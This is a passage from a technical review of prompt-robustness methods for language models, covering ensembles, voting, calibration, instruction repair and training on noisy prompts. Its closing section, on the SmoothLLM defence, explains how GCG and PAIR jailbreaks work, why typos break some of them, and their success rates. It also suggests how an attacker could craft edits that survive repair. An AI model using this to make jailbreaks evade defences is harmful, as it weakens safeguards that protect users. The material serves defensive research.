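The available measurements come from panels of different models and show high correlation. Zhang recorded daily buy and sell calls on US shares from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters. Share prices are an extreme case, because the three models nearly always recommended buying and shares tend to rise and fall together. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that panels of language models were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on three datasets of textual inference, a task similar to QNLI. Changing the prompt or the temperature made little difference.

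*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one, which probably explains part of the gap.

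When one model answers every version of an instruction, the answers depend on the same weights and training data, so their errors are probably at least as correlated as those of different models. If the model lacks the relevant fact or misclassifies a sarcastic review, rewording the instruction is unlikely to help. A wrong label in the dataset also causes shared errors, because every version that produces the correct answer is then counted as wrong.

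The clean accuracy that Agrawal and colleagues report fits this account. It was 80.1% without a defence and 80.0% with the ensemble, averaged over two models and three datasets. Another reason for their versions to agree on clean input is that the repairs barely change the instructions, so the vote is among five near-copies. On damaged instructions the repairs differ more, and the ensemble reduced the average PDR.

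More varied prompts might make the errors less alike. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The open model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem with the same prompt, and a vote weighted by confidence chose the answer. This method averaged 39.3 out of 50 over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then replaced some of the eight prompts with others that prescribed a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38, all within the ordinary variation between runs.

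Nitarach argues that varied prompts had nothing left to reduce because the correlation between attempts was already below zero, but the calculation of that correlation is faulty. It estimates the model's accuracy on a problem from the same N attempts whose correlation it then measures, so the result is −1/(N − 1) on every problem where the attempts disagree, whatever the answers were. That is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.067 for 16, and both values are among those reported. The scores still suggest that sampling at temperature 1 gives about as much useful variety as changing the prompt does, at least in mathematics.

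### Averaging the probabilities

An ensemble can also average the probabilities that the model gives each label and return the label with the highest average:

ŷ(x) = argmax over c of (1/n) · Σᵢ p(c | Pᵢ, x)

Averaging the probabilities from each version uses information that a vote discards, because a vote counts a label with probability 0.51 the same as one with 0.99. However, a single version can outweigh the rest. For example, if four versions give the right label a probability of 0.6 and the fifth gives it 0.01, the average is (4 · 0.6 + 0.01)/5 = 0.482. With two labels, the wrong one averages 0.518 and wins, although a vote would pick the right label by four to one.

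Averaging does better than voting when the minority is both right and confident. If three versions give the right label a probability of 0.45 and two give it 0.95, the average is 0.65, so averaging picks the right label, while voting rejects it by three to two. Which method works better depends on whether confident versions tend to be right. A badly formatted prompt can make a model confidently wrong, and averaging offers little protection against that.

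Averaging probabilities limits how much harm one version can do. With two labels and five versions, a single version that gives the right label a probability of zero can change the result only if the other four give it an average of 0.625 or less. Adding logits, the unbounded scores that a model converts into probabilities, removes this limit. *SecPE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds logits in a system that runs prompt ensembles on encrypted data. Suppose that four versions give the right label a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.0001. The average is 0.72, so averaging picks the right label, but the summed logits are higher for the wrong one.

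Voting has its own weakness when there are many labels. Suppose five versions each give the right label a probability of 0.35 and each give a different wrong label 0.40. The vote is a five-way tie among wrong labels, whereas averaging the probabilities favours the right one. Ties can also occur when most versions correctly rule out a wrong label. However, voting needs only the labels, and companies that sell access to closed models don't always provide probabilities.

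### Template ensembles

A template ensemble applies the same idea to the format of the prompt. The versions may differ only in separators, capitalisation, or the words that introduce the text and the answer. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin proposed the method in *Mind Your Format* (2024) after finding that a poor format could reduce even strong models to guessing. They tested 21 models on four classification datasets, with 216 possible formats for one dataset and 168 for each of the others.

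The best format was hard to choose in advance. Voronov and colleagues compared the ten best formats for pairs of models and found little overlap in most cases, even between models of the same family. Adding examples to the prompt could also change which formats worked best. A user who had tuned a format would therefore have to repeat the tuning after almost any change to the model or the examples, whereas an ensemble needs no tuning.

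Voronov and colleagues averaged probabilities over five randomly chosen formats instead of voting, which had done poorly in early experiments on tasks with many classes. Accuracy usually stopped improving at four or five formats, and smaller ensembles sometimes did worse than a single format when they included a bad one. The results below are for SST-2, the film-review dataset, with two solved examples in the prompt. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

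| Model | One format | Average of five formats |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 65% ± 17 | 74% ± 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 77% ± 16 | 81% ± 0 |
| Falcon 40B | 79% ± 17 | 93% ± 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 79% ± 17 | 85% ± 9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83% ± 14 | 95% ± 1 |

The gains are large, and the variation drops by more than averaging alone would produce. If an ensemble's accuracy were just the mean accuracy of five random formats, the standard deviation for Falcon 40B would fall from 17 points to about 8, but it fell to 1. The formats must often have failed on different samples, unlike the repaired instructions in Agrawal and colleagues' work. These models are now obsolete, and most of them were not trained to follow instructions.

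Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *When Punctuation Matters*. They tested eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten formats and up to 1,000 samples per task. Averaging over five formats reduced the spread between formats by a statistically significant amount on four of the eight models. But accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting. They found that one format in the ensemble sometimes did badly and pulled the average down.

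Both studies averaged probabilities, so the difference between averaging and voting can't explain why one found a gain and the other a loss. The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Voronov and colleagues compared the ensemble with the mean accuracy over formats, while Seleznyov and colleagues used the median for each task. If four formats score 85% and a fifth scores 50%, the mean is 78% and the median is 85%. An ensemble that scores 82% is then 4 points above the mean but 3 points below the median. An ensemble can thus protect a user who might have picked the bad format and still lower accuracy for a user with a typical one.

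The models and formats also differed. Falcon and Llama 2 often did very badly under an unlucky format, so an ensemble had a lot of room to improve their results. The formats used with them also varied in wording, such as "sentiment: positive" and "A positive piece.", whereas Seleznyov and colleagues changed only details such as punctuation, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options.

### Voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

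Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. They used a majority vote for these models because it doesn't require access to probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, one format | Accuracy, vote | Spread, one format | Spread, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

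The vote reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 model-task combinations, and by at least 44% in nine of those. Accuracy rose by a tenth of a point over ten tasks, which is too small to count as an improvement.

Both large models were much less sensitive to format than small ones, whose spread on the same ten tasks was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some individual tasks, though, the large models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points. Newer models have since replaced both large models and may well be even less sensitive.

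Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the better result to voting, arguing that one bad format affects the most common answer less than it affects the average. The arithmetic supports this, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of voting from that of the choice of model. They averaged on small models and voted on large ones, which had fewer bad formats to begin with. Testing both methods on the same models would settle the question.

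The results are compatible with the idea that the benefit of an ensemble depends on how much the formats differ in accuracy. When some formats fail badly, an ensemble is much more accurate than a randomly chosen format, and voting should limit the damage from the bad ones better than averaging does. When all formats work about equally well, as they mostly do for large models, an ensemble makes the results steadier without changing accuracy.

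### Batch calibration as a cheaper alternative

In the same comparison on open models, a method that runs each prompt only once did better than the template ensemble. Batch calibration assumes that a format can bias a model towards one label regardless of the sample. It estimates this bias by averaging the log-probability of each label over a batch of samples, and subtracts that average before choosing:

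ŷ(x) = argmax over c of [ log p(c | x) − mean over the batch of log p(c | x′) ]

Suppose that under one format the average log-probability is −0.3 for "positive" and −1.5 for "negative". A review scores −0.5 for "positive" and −0.93 for "negative", so the model would label it positive. But the model labels nearly every review positive under this format, and subtracting the averages corrects for that bias. The scores become −0.2 for "positive" and 0.57 for "negative", so the label changes to negative.

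Batch calibration raised accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six, with almost no extra computation. Its weakness is that it assumes labels are fairly balanced. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by making one class account for 90% of the samples. Batch calibration's average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while the template ensemble's improved slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3. A company that screens messages for rare abuse would face this problem, because calibration would push the model towards reporting abuse too often. The method also needs probabilities and applies only to classification.

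All eight models were also less sensitive to format when the researchers compared the probabilities of the allowed labels than when they let the model write its answer freely. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation over formats was about 1.5 points with label probabilities and 16 with freely written answers. Part of the variation that a vote removes on closed models may therefore come from how the model writes its answer.

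### Votes over hand-written instructions

In a vote over several versions of an instruction, separately written versions can differ more than a set of repairs can. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, wrote four prompts for judging whether a text argues for or against a claim. Two were long and two short, and two asked for a word and two for a single letter. They ran all four on ten models, from Llama 3.1 1B to GPT-5.2.

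A simple vote beat the average single prompt by 4.4 points on UKP and 2.6 on Args.me, two collections of arguments. Since four votes can tie, Pietroń and colleagues also tried breaking ties with the model's own estimate of its certainty, which raised the gains to 4.5 and 2.8 points. Weighting every vote by certainty gave a smaller gain on UKP, 2.4 points. One small model often output a certainty of zero even though it did better than chance.

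With tie-breaking, GPT-5.2 rose from 78.0% to 80.4% on UKP and from 91.9% to 92.4% on Args.me. The UKP gain is still far smaller than it would be if the votes' errors were independent, since even three such votes at 78% would reach about 88%. The open model gpt-oss-120b gained more on UKP, rising from 77.2% to 82.1%.

These gains are measured against the average prompt, so a user who already had the best of the four would gain less. Some of the improvement may also come from repetition alone, since the models sampled answers at temperature 0.6 and running one prompt four times would also have reduced the randomness. Leaving out a weak prompt helped some models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9% with the best three prompts and 71.4% with all four. But the prompt to leave out differed between models, and GPT-5.2 did best with all four.

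A vote makes answers more repeatable even where it does little for accuracy. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 instructions with the same meaning for sorting questions by the type of answer required. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording, and two wordings gave the same label about 71% of the time. When Liu took votes over ten wordings, agreement between votes rose to about 95%. That figure is probably too high, because groups of ten drawn from 20 wordings usually share several wordings.

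Agreement of this kind doesn't show that the labels are right. Liu points out that if a model is biased, a vote will repeat the biased answer more reliably, and calls this "stubborn consistency". The evidence is a test in which models rated political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness and chose the exact level only about 30% of the time under any wording. The term overstates this result, because the models often made different mistakes under different wordings, with pairs of wordings giving the same level for only 46% to 71% of the claims.

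### Answers in free text

A majority vote works only if answers can match. Two good summaries of the same article will almost never be identical, so five versions of the instruction would produce five answers with one vote each. The same problem affects translations, emails and most computer code. For these tasks, an ensemble needs another way to compare or combine the answers.

The easiest solution is to vote only on a part of the answer that can match across versions. In mathematics, this is usually the final number, and the vote ignores the working. Some jailbreak defences reduce each reply to whether the model refused. If there is no such part, a second model can group answers that mean the same thing and take the largest group, or read all the answers and choose one. Either way, the result depends on the second model's judgement.

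The model can also average while it writes. At each step it computes its next-token probabilities under all five instructions, averages them and adds one token to a shared text. MonoPara, the paraphrasing method described earlier, combines two sets of probabilities in a similar way. Averaging this way produces a single answer without any comparison, but it needs access to probabilities at every step, and one bad instruction can still distort the average.

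Recent work on reasoning tasks focuses on choosing answers by quality instead of frequency. Zhang and colleagues describe a form of ensembling in which a verifier estimates the probability that each line of reasoning leads to the right answer, and the ensemble adds up these estimates. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining whether the reasoning is valid, because correlated models can agree on a wrong answer. In principle, this could recover a correct minority answer, which a vote always discards.

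Nitarach's mathematics results suggest how much might be gained by selecting answers better than voting does. An analysis by the competition's hosts found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, against an average of 39.3 for the vote. The gap of about six problems is an upper estimate, because the vote used only eight attempts, and fewer problems would have had a correct answer among them. Nitarach suggests checking candidate answers with code, but did not test this.

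Summaries and letters have no such check, so a panel of models would have to judge which answer is best. Shared errors affect that choice as well. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was worth only 2.0 independent votes.

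## Both methods tested on the same perturbed instructions

Agrawal and colleagues tested perplexity smoothing and instruction ensembling on the same perturbed instructions. Ensembling, which votes over five versions of the instruction, cut the average loss by a third, while perplexity smoothing, which searches for a low-perplexity version, increased it by about a sixth. Both did worse than a simpler method that asks the model once to correct the instruction and then uses the corrected text for every sample.

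### The design of the test

The test used the open models Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large, an older Google model with fewer than a billion parameters. Each model labelled samples from CoLA (about 1,000 sentences), QNLI and SST-2. Each dataset had six instructions, none with solved examples. Three state the task directly, and three first give the model a role.

Agrawal and colleagues perturbed every instruction with both DeepWordBug's character edits and TextFooler's word swaps. In both cases, a search picked the most harmful edits. Two models, three datasets and six instructions gave 36 cases for each kind of perturbation, or 72 in all. The search did not account for the defences, so every method received the same perturbed text.

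Without a defence, the perturbations did less damage than in earlier measurements. The average PDR was 0.174 for word swaps and 0.077 for character edits, whereas PromptRobust (Zhu et al.), which covered a wider range of models, reported 0.35 and 0.18 on SST-2, and 0.43 and 0.27 on CoLA. Llama 3 lost more than three times as much as Flan-T5 (0.192 against 0.059), although it is larger and newer. A likely reason is that Flan-T5's training data included all three datasets, so it may recognise the task from the sample and the labels even when the instruction is garbled.

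### Self-denoising

In self-denoising, the model that will carry out the task first repairs the instruction. It uses the same repair prompt as the ensemble, which includes a warning that an attack may have altered the sentence. One of the prompt's three examples turns "Can the ratio between the offered penalty be entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" back into a question about "the relationship between the given sentences". The model writes only one repair, at temperature 0.

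Agrawal and colleagues also tried two extensions. In repeated self-denoising, the model is given its own repaired text with the same prompt, for up to five rounds or until the text stops changing. Stopping early doesn't affect the result, because at temperature 0 an unchanged text would stay the same in every later round.

The other extension first trains the model to repair damaged text, before the test. The training set, AdvMix, has 2,882 pairs of damaged and intact texts, of which only 352 are instructions. The rest are ordinary samples from AdvGLUE, a benchmark of texts altered by attacks. Training uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. The trained model then repairs each instruction repeatedly, as before.

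### Representation alignment

Representation alignment leaves the damaged text as it is and trains the model to process it as if it were sound. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector. Agrawal and colleagues averaged these vectors over the instruction at a middle layer, which gives one vector h(i) for the sound instruction i and another, h(i′), for the damaged version i′. Training reduces the cosine distance between them,

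1 − h(i) · h(i′) / ( |h(i)| |h(i′)| )

which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The method also uses LoRA and AdvMix. The added matrices are active only while the model reads the damaged text, so the vector for the sound text stays fixed as the target. For Llama 3 the chosen layer was number 16 of 32. Agrawal and colleagues expected a middle layer to capture both simple features, which should help with misspellings, and meaning in context, which should help with word swaps.

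The idea comes from *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) by Sun, Shaib and Wallace. They collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students and found that models usually did worse with these than with wordings from their training data. On average, the largest Flan-T5 model even did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a suitable new one.

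To fix this, they put a few trainable vectors in front of the input and adjusted them until the model made similar predictions under an instruction and its paraphrases. On new instructions for a set of BIG-bench tasks, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 3B and from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca 7B. Training the same vectors without requiring similar predictions raised accuracy by only 0.2 and 0.1 points, so that requirement accounted for nearly all of the improvement, at least for those two models.

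### The results

The table gives the averages that Agrawal and colleagues report. Lower PDR is better.

| Method | PDR, word swaps | PDR, character edits | Average PDR compared with no defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.174 | 0.077 | – | 80.1% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | 16.3% higher | 79.3% |
| Instruction ensembling | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% lower | 80.0% |
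| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% lower | 79.8% |
| Self-denoising | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% lower | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% lower | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% lower | 79.1% |

The percentages in the fourth column are relative changes in a fairly small loss of accuracy. Combining average PDR with clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy on damaged instructions, which is about 70% with no defence, 68% with perplexity smoothing, 73% with ensembling or alignment, 74% with self-denoising and 75% with the fine-tuned version. The best method recovers about half of the ten points lost to the damage.

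Perplexity smoothing did worse than no defence, lowering clean accuracy by 0.8 points and raising PDR for both kinds of perturbation, both models and all three datasets. PDR rose by 43% on character edits, compared with 5% on word swaps. A likely reason for the larger rise is that the method hides each misspelt word before choosing a replacement, so it cannot use the word's spelling.

Self-denoising also rewrites the instruction, but the model can read the misspelt word while it does so. Its PDR on character edits was 0.016, about a seventh of that for smoothing. Part of this difference may arise because Llama 3, which makes the repairs, is far more capable than the small models that smoothing relies on. But self-denoising also did better than smoothing when Flan-T5 repaired its own instructions, with a PDR over both kinds of damage of 0.025 compared with 0.078.

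### One repair against a vote over five

Self-denoising and the ensemble share a prompt, so comparing them shows whether a vote over five sampled repairs beats a single repair at temperature 0. The single repair did as well on word swaps and better on character edits. It was also ahead on all three datasets and both models, though by only 0.001 on Flan-T5. It takes about a fifth of the compute because each input needs one run instead of five.

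The most likely explanation is that the model's first choice is nearly always right for a misspelling. "Clahsify" has one plausible correction, so sampling at temperature 1 can only introduce errors. The right correction for a word swap is less clear. If "emotion" has replaced "sentiment", the most likely repair may keep the wrong word while one of the sampled repairs may restore the right one, so sampling does some good as well as some harm.

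Voting should remove most of the harm from faulty repairs if they are rare and unrelated to each other. The gap on character edits suggests that they were fairly common or tended to occur on the same samples, but Agrawal and colleagues do not report how often repairs were faulty. They also do not report results for a single repair sampled at temperature 1, which would separate the effect of sampling from that of voting. The vote may well have done better than its five versions did individually and still done worse than the single repair at temperature 0.

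Ensembling removed about half of the loss from character edits and a quarter of the loss from word swaps, so it helped more with the subtler damage. It looks weak on character edits only when compared with self-denoising, which removed almost four fifths of that loss. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that ensembling and alignment suit damage that changes the meaning of an instruction a lot, and may be unsuitable for subtler damage, but for ensembling these figures support only part of that claim.

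On these figures, a single repair does nearly as well as repeated repair, which Agrawal and colleagues present as particularly effective. Repeating the repair reduced average PDR from about 0.073 to 0.070, a gain of roughly a quarter of a point of accuracy, but on QNLI PDR rose from 0.085 to 0.091.

### Why word swaps are harder to repair

A misspelled word is usually still identifiable, but swapping a word can remove the meaning altogether. Agrawal and colleagues measured how much each perturbed instruction differed in meaning from its original by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. TextFooler's word swaps changed the meaning more than DeepWordBug's character edits did. Within each group, instructions closer in meaning to the original lost less accuracy, with correlations of −0.70 for character edits and −0.55 for word swaps.

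Compared with untrained repeated repair, fine-tuning cut PDR on word swaps from 0.125 to 0.072 but doubled it on character edits, from 0.015 to 0.030. It also had the lowest clean accuracy of any method tested. By the rough estimate above, it gained about 0.7 points on damaged instructions and lost 0.9 on clean ones.

The gain on word swaps may not carry over to other perturbations, because the training data, AdvMix, contains texts altered by TextFooler and DeepWordBug. Agrawal and colleagues kept the three test datasets out of the training data, but not the two attacks. TextFooler picks replacements from a fixed table of similar words, so the same substitutions tend to recur, and a model can learn to reverse them. Representation alignment, which came second on word swaps, used the same training data, so its gain may not carry over either.

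Even the untrained versions had some help of this kind. In all three examples in the repair prompt, a word swap has replaced "sentences" with "condemns" or "penalty". All six CoLA instructions contain the word "sentence", so the prompt may have shown the model how to undo a swap used in the test. The ensemble used the same examples, but perplexity smoothing used none.

### How far the results carry

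Agrawal and colleagues give averages without confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which differences would recur in a second run. In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.41 across instructions for the same two attacks on SST-2 and CoLA. If Agrawal and colleagues' results vary as much, an average over 36 cases would have a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, which is larger than most of the differences in the table.

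That estimate is too pessimistic for comparing defences. The losses in this test were smaller and probably varied less, and every method faced the same instructions, which cancels some of the variation. Perplexity smoothing looks reliably worse than the other defences, since it had the highest PDR in every breakdown. But ensembling and alignment are effectively tied, and self-denoising leads both by only about 0.01 in average PDR.

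All three tasks have two labels, which limits how large a drop the test can measure. A model that can no longer follow the instruction but still picks one of two equally common labels gets about half the samples right. For a model with 80% clean accuracy, that is a PDR of 0.375. A bad instruction for extracting names or writing a summary could cause a much larger drop.

*Robustness of Prompting* (2025) gives some evidence that repair works outside such tasks. Its method damages texts automatically and uses the results to build prompts for correcting errors in the input, which improved robustness on arithmetic, commonsense and logical reasoning. This supports the general idea of correcting the text first, but the paper does not repeat the test on damaged instructions.

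The two models are also small and now obsolete. Romanou and colleagues found that typos still lower the scores of much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so a defence could still help. A stronger model should make better repairs, but it may also need them less because it understands the damaged instruction well enough. Only a new test could show which effect is larger. It could also combine different kinds of damage, which Agrawal and colleagues applied separately. When Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in a row to questions for Qwen3-8B, some pairs lowered its score by as much as 45%, far more than either alteration did alone.

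Finally, the search attacked the undefended model. This is a reasonable approximation of accidental errors, which are not chosen to defeat a repair prompt. But an attacker who knew about self-denoising could search for edits that survive it, such as replacing "grammatically correct" with "factually correct", which gives the model no reason to suspect an error. The figures are therefore weak evidence of protection from a deliberate attacker.

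### Training on damaged instructions

An alternative to repairing instructions is to train a model on damaged ones, which adds no extra step when the model is used. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on about 123,000 instruction-response pairs. They damaged none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions, either by deleting stop words or by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words. These edits were random, so probably less harmful than edits found by a search.

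Training on damaged instructions brought only a small benefit on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When every test instruction was damaged, Llama 3.1 70B scored 72.8% after this training, compared with 71.4% after training on undamaged instructions. Its score on undamaged test instructions also rose, from 78.1% to 78.6%. The other three models gained half a percentage point or less on the damaged test.

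Gains were larger on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but they may have come from undoing harm caused by training on undamaged instructions. Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.9% with every instruction damaged. Training on undamaged instructions lowered that to 50.6%, while its score on undamaged instructions hardly changed. When half of the training instructions were damaged, it scored 54.8%. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also gives evidence that instruction tuning improves results on clean input but may make models more vulnerable to typos.

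The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are hard to believe. After training on undamaged instructions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.6% with no test instructions damaged, 12.6% with a quarter damaged and 44.6% with all of them damaged. More damage should not raise the score. The scores at intermediate levels of damage are roughly proportional to the share of damaged instructions, as if most answers to the undamaged ones had been marked wrong. A fault in the evaluation seems more likely than a real effect, so these figures are poor evidence for or against the method.

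Seleznyov and colleagues trained models on varied prompt formats, but this significantly reduced the spread in accuracy between formats on only one of eight models and increased it on another. Accuracy itself rose substantially because the training used labelled examples. When those examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting. Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers made both accuracy and spread worse than training on varied formats alone.

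### Training on many sound wordings

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compare training methods more broadly in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets of other task types. Each dataset had several prompt templates, which differed in wording and structure but contained no deliberate errors. The main score was ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the expected answer appears, in order, in the model's output.

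Sadrieh and Štefánik compared several ways of distributing the templates among the small batches of examples a model learns from. The simplest, using one template per batch and varying it between batches, worked about as well as any and gave the most reliable gains under the worst template. It raised the worst-template score from 0.210 with ordinary training to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. The 8-billion-parameter models gained less, and several of the methods significantly lowered the worst score on Llama 3.1 8B.

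Putting every template for an example into the same batch worked less well, narrowing the gap between templates mostly by lowering the best score. Sadrieh and Štefánik traced this to conflicting updates, in which different templates pushed 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions.

They also tested two more elaborate methods. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities under different wordings, and CoIN trains it to form similar internal representations of equivalent prompts. Neither reliably beat the simple approach. CoIN separated equivalent from different prompts very well when the input included the answer, but lost much of that advantage when the input was only the prompt. PPCL made the Llama models' predictions more consistent on data like the training data, but not on new tasks. The alignment method of Agrawal and colleagues avoids CoIN's difficulty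 because it compares instructions without their answers, but it too may work less well on damage unlike that in its training data.

After every method, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance. This gap is not comparable with the much lower PDRs in the test of damaged instructions, because PDR is an average over damaged versions of an instruction, while the gap is between the two extremes of a set of sound ones. Some templates also require differently worded answers, which may be harder to match, so part of the gap may not come from the instruction. Self-denoising offers no obvious way to close the gap, since a sound but poorly chosen wording contains no errors for the model to correct.

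## Random edits and a majority vote against jailbreak prompts

Self-denoising removes errors from a prompt so that the model can follow it. SmoothLLM instead adds random typos to every prompt to try to disrupt jailbreaks. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) based this defence on the observation that some machine-made jailbreaks stop working when a few of their characters change. The defence stopped almost all such attacks on the models of 2023. It does much less against jailbreaks written in readable prose, and in 2026 tests it protected some newer models less well.

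### The procedure

1. Make N copies of the prompt, typically ten.
2. In each copy, alter a random q% of the characters.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Judge whether each answer gives the forbidden content. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases or another language model.
5. If more than half of the answers do, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others at random.

A tie counts as blocked, so with ten copies an attack must succeed on at least six. Robey and colleagues tested three kinds of edit, each shown here with three edits to an invented 24-character prompt.

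| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | name the capital of Peru |
| Insert: add a random character after each chosen one | na7me the ca%pital of PeQru |
| Swap: replace each chosen character with a random one | n7me the c%pital of PQru |
| Patch: replace a run of neighbouring characters | name the cx&4tal of Peru |

The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt because an attack could be anywhere in it, or there may be no attack at all. They therefore also lower accuracy on ordinary prompts, so Robey and colleagues tried a variant that answers the original prompt.

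A graphics processor can generate the answers to all ten copies together. With swap edits, Vicuna took 3.7 seconds per prompt for two copies and 4.2 seconds for ten. GCG, the automatic search for jailbreak suffixes, used about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes to find one suffix.

### Why typos break some attacks and not others

GCG tries out replacement tokens and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. The result works as an exact string, and nothing in the search favours strings that would survive a typo. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how quickly such suffixes fail. On Llama 2 with swap edits, the success rate after i changes to the suffix was roughly

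0.292 · e^(−0.376·i) + 0.013

They explain the shape of the curve by assuming that an attack depends on a few critical characters and that each edit has the same chance of hitting one. An exponential decay rate of 0.376 implies a chance of about 31% per edit. The success rate falls from about 30% with no edits to 4% after six, then levels off at 1.3%.

PAIR's readable jailbreaks depend on the prompt's meaning, so a model that can follow "clahsify it as positive or negative" can also follow a misspelt role-play. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value.

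Editing whole words changes the meaning more. Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit, using ten copies and a rate of 10%. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Edit | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95 | 98 |
| Characters inserted | 6 | 78 |
| Characters swapped | 3 | 72 |
| Characters patched | 10 | 78 |
| Words inserted | 23 | 60 |
| Words deleted | 26 | 60 |
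| Words substituted | 17 | 50 |

Neither kind of edit was best against both attacks, and even the best word edit let half of the PAIR prompts through. Some related defences delete text instead of altering it. RA-LLM, for example, removes randomly chosen tokens from each copy, according to *EvoDefense* (2026).

### What the vote adds

Let α be the chance that one edited copy fails to produce the forbidden answer. SmoothLLM edits the copies independently, so the vote blocks the attack with probability

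Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

This is the earlier formula for independent votes, except that a tie now counts as a block. The table gives the result for one, two and ten copies.

| Block rate per copy | Two copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.953 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.994 |

If each copy blocks an attack 80% of the time, a vote over ten copies blocks it almost always. If each copy blocks it only 40% of the time, the ten-copy vote does worse than a single copy. The break-even point is about 42%. Two copies always do better than one because a tie counts as a block, so one blocked copy is enough. For the same reason, two copies protect better than ten against an attack that usually survives the edits.

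The formula suits SmoothLLM better than instruction ensembling because the random edits to any one prompt are independent, whereas several repairs of one text can inherit the same mistake. However, α differs between prompts, so using an average α can overstate the protection, as it can with ensembling. For example, if four fifths of the attacks always fail and one fifth always succeed, ten copies block 80% of them, but the formula gives 99.4% for the average α.

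Robey and colleagues found that the vote matters for GCG. With 10% of characters swapped, GCG succeeded against Vicuna 13.9% of the time when the defence used two copies, and less than 1% of the time when it used more than six. An attack must succeed on both copies to beat a vote of two, so at least 13.9% of attacks must have succeeded on a single copy. They also write that changing 10% of a suffix's characters can by itself reduce the success rate below 1%. That figure appears to come from runs of the complete defence with up to ten copies, so it doesn't show that editing a single copy has that effect.

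### Protection on the models of 2023

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Swap edits on more than six copies of the prompt reduced both rates to below 1%. Robey and colleagues also used suffixes found on these two models to attack five commercial systems, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. SmoothLLM again reduced the success rate to below 1%, although the attack had rarely worked on some of these systems even without a defence. Suffixes from Vicuna, for example, had succeeded on Claude 2 only 1.6% of the time.

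With ten copies of the prompt and 5% of characters edited, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4, and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. In the same comparison, deleting words that are not in a dictionary reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 10% but did nothing against PAIR.

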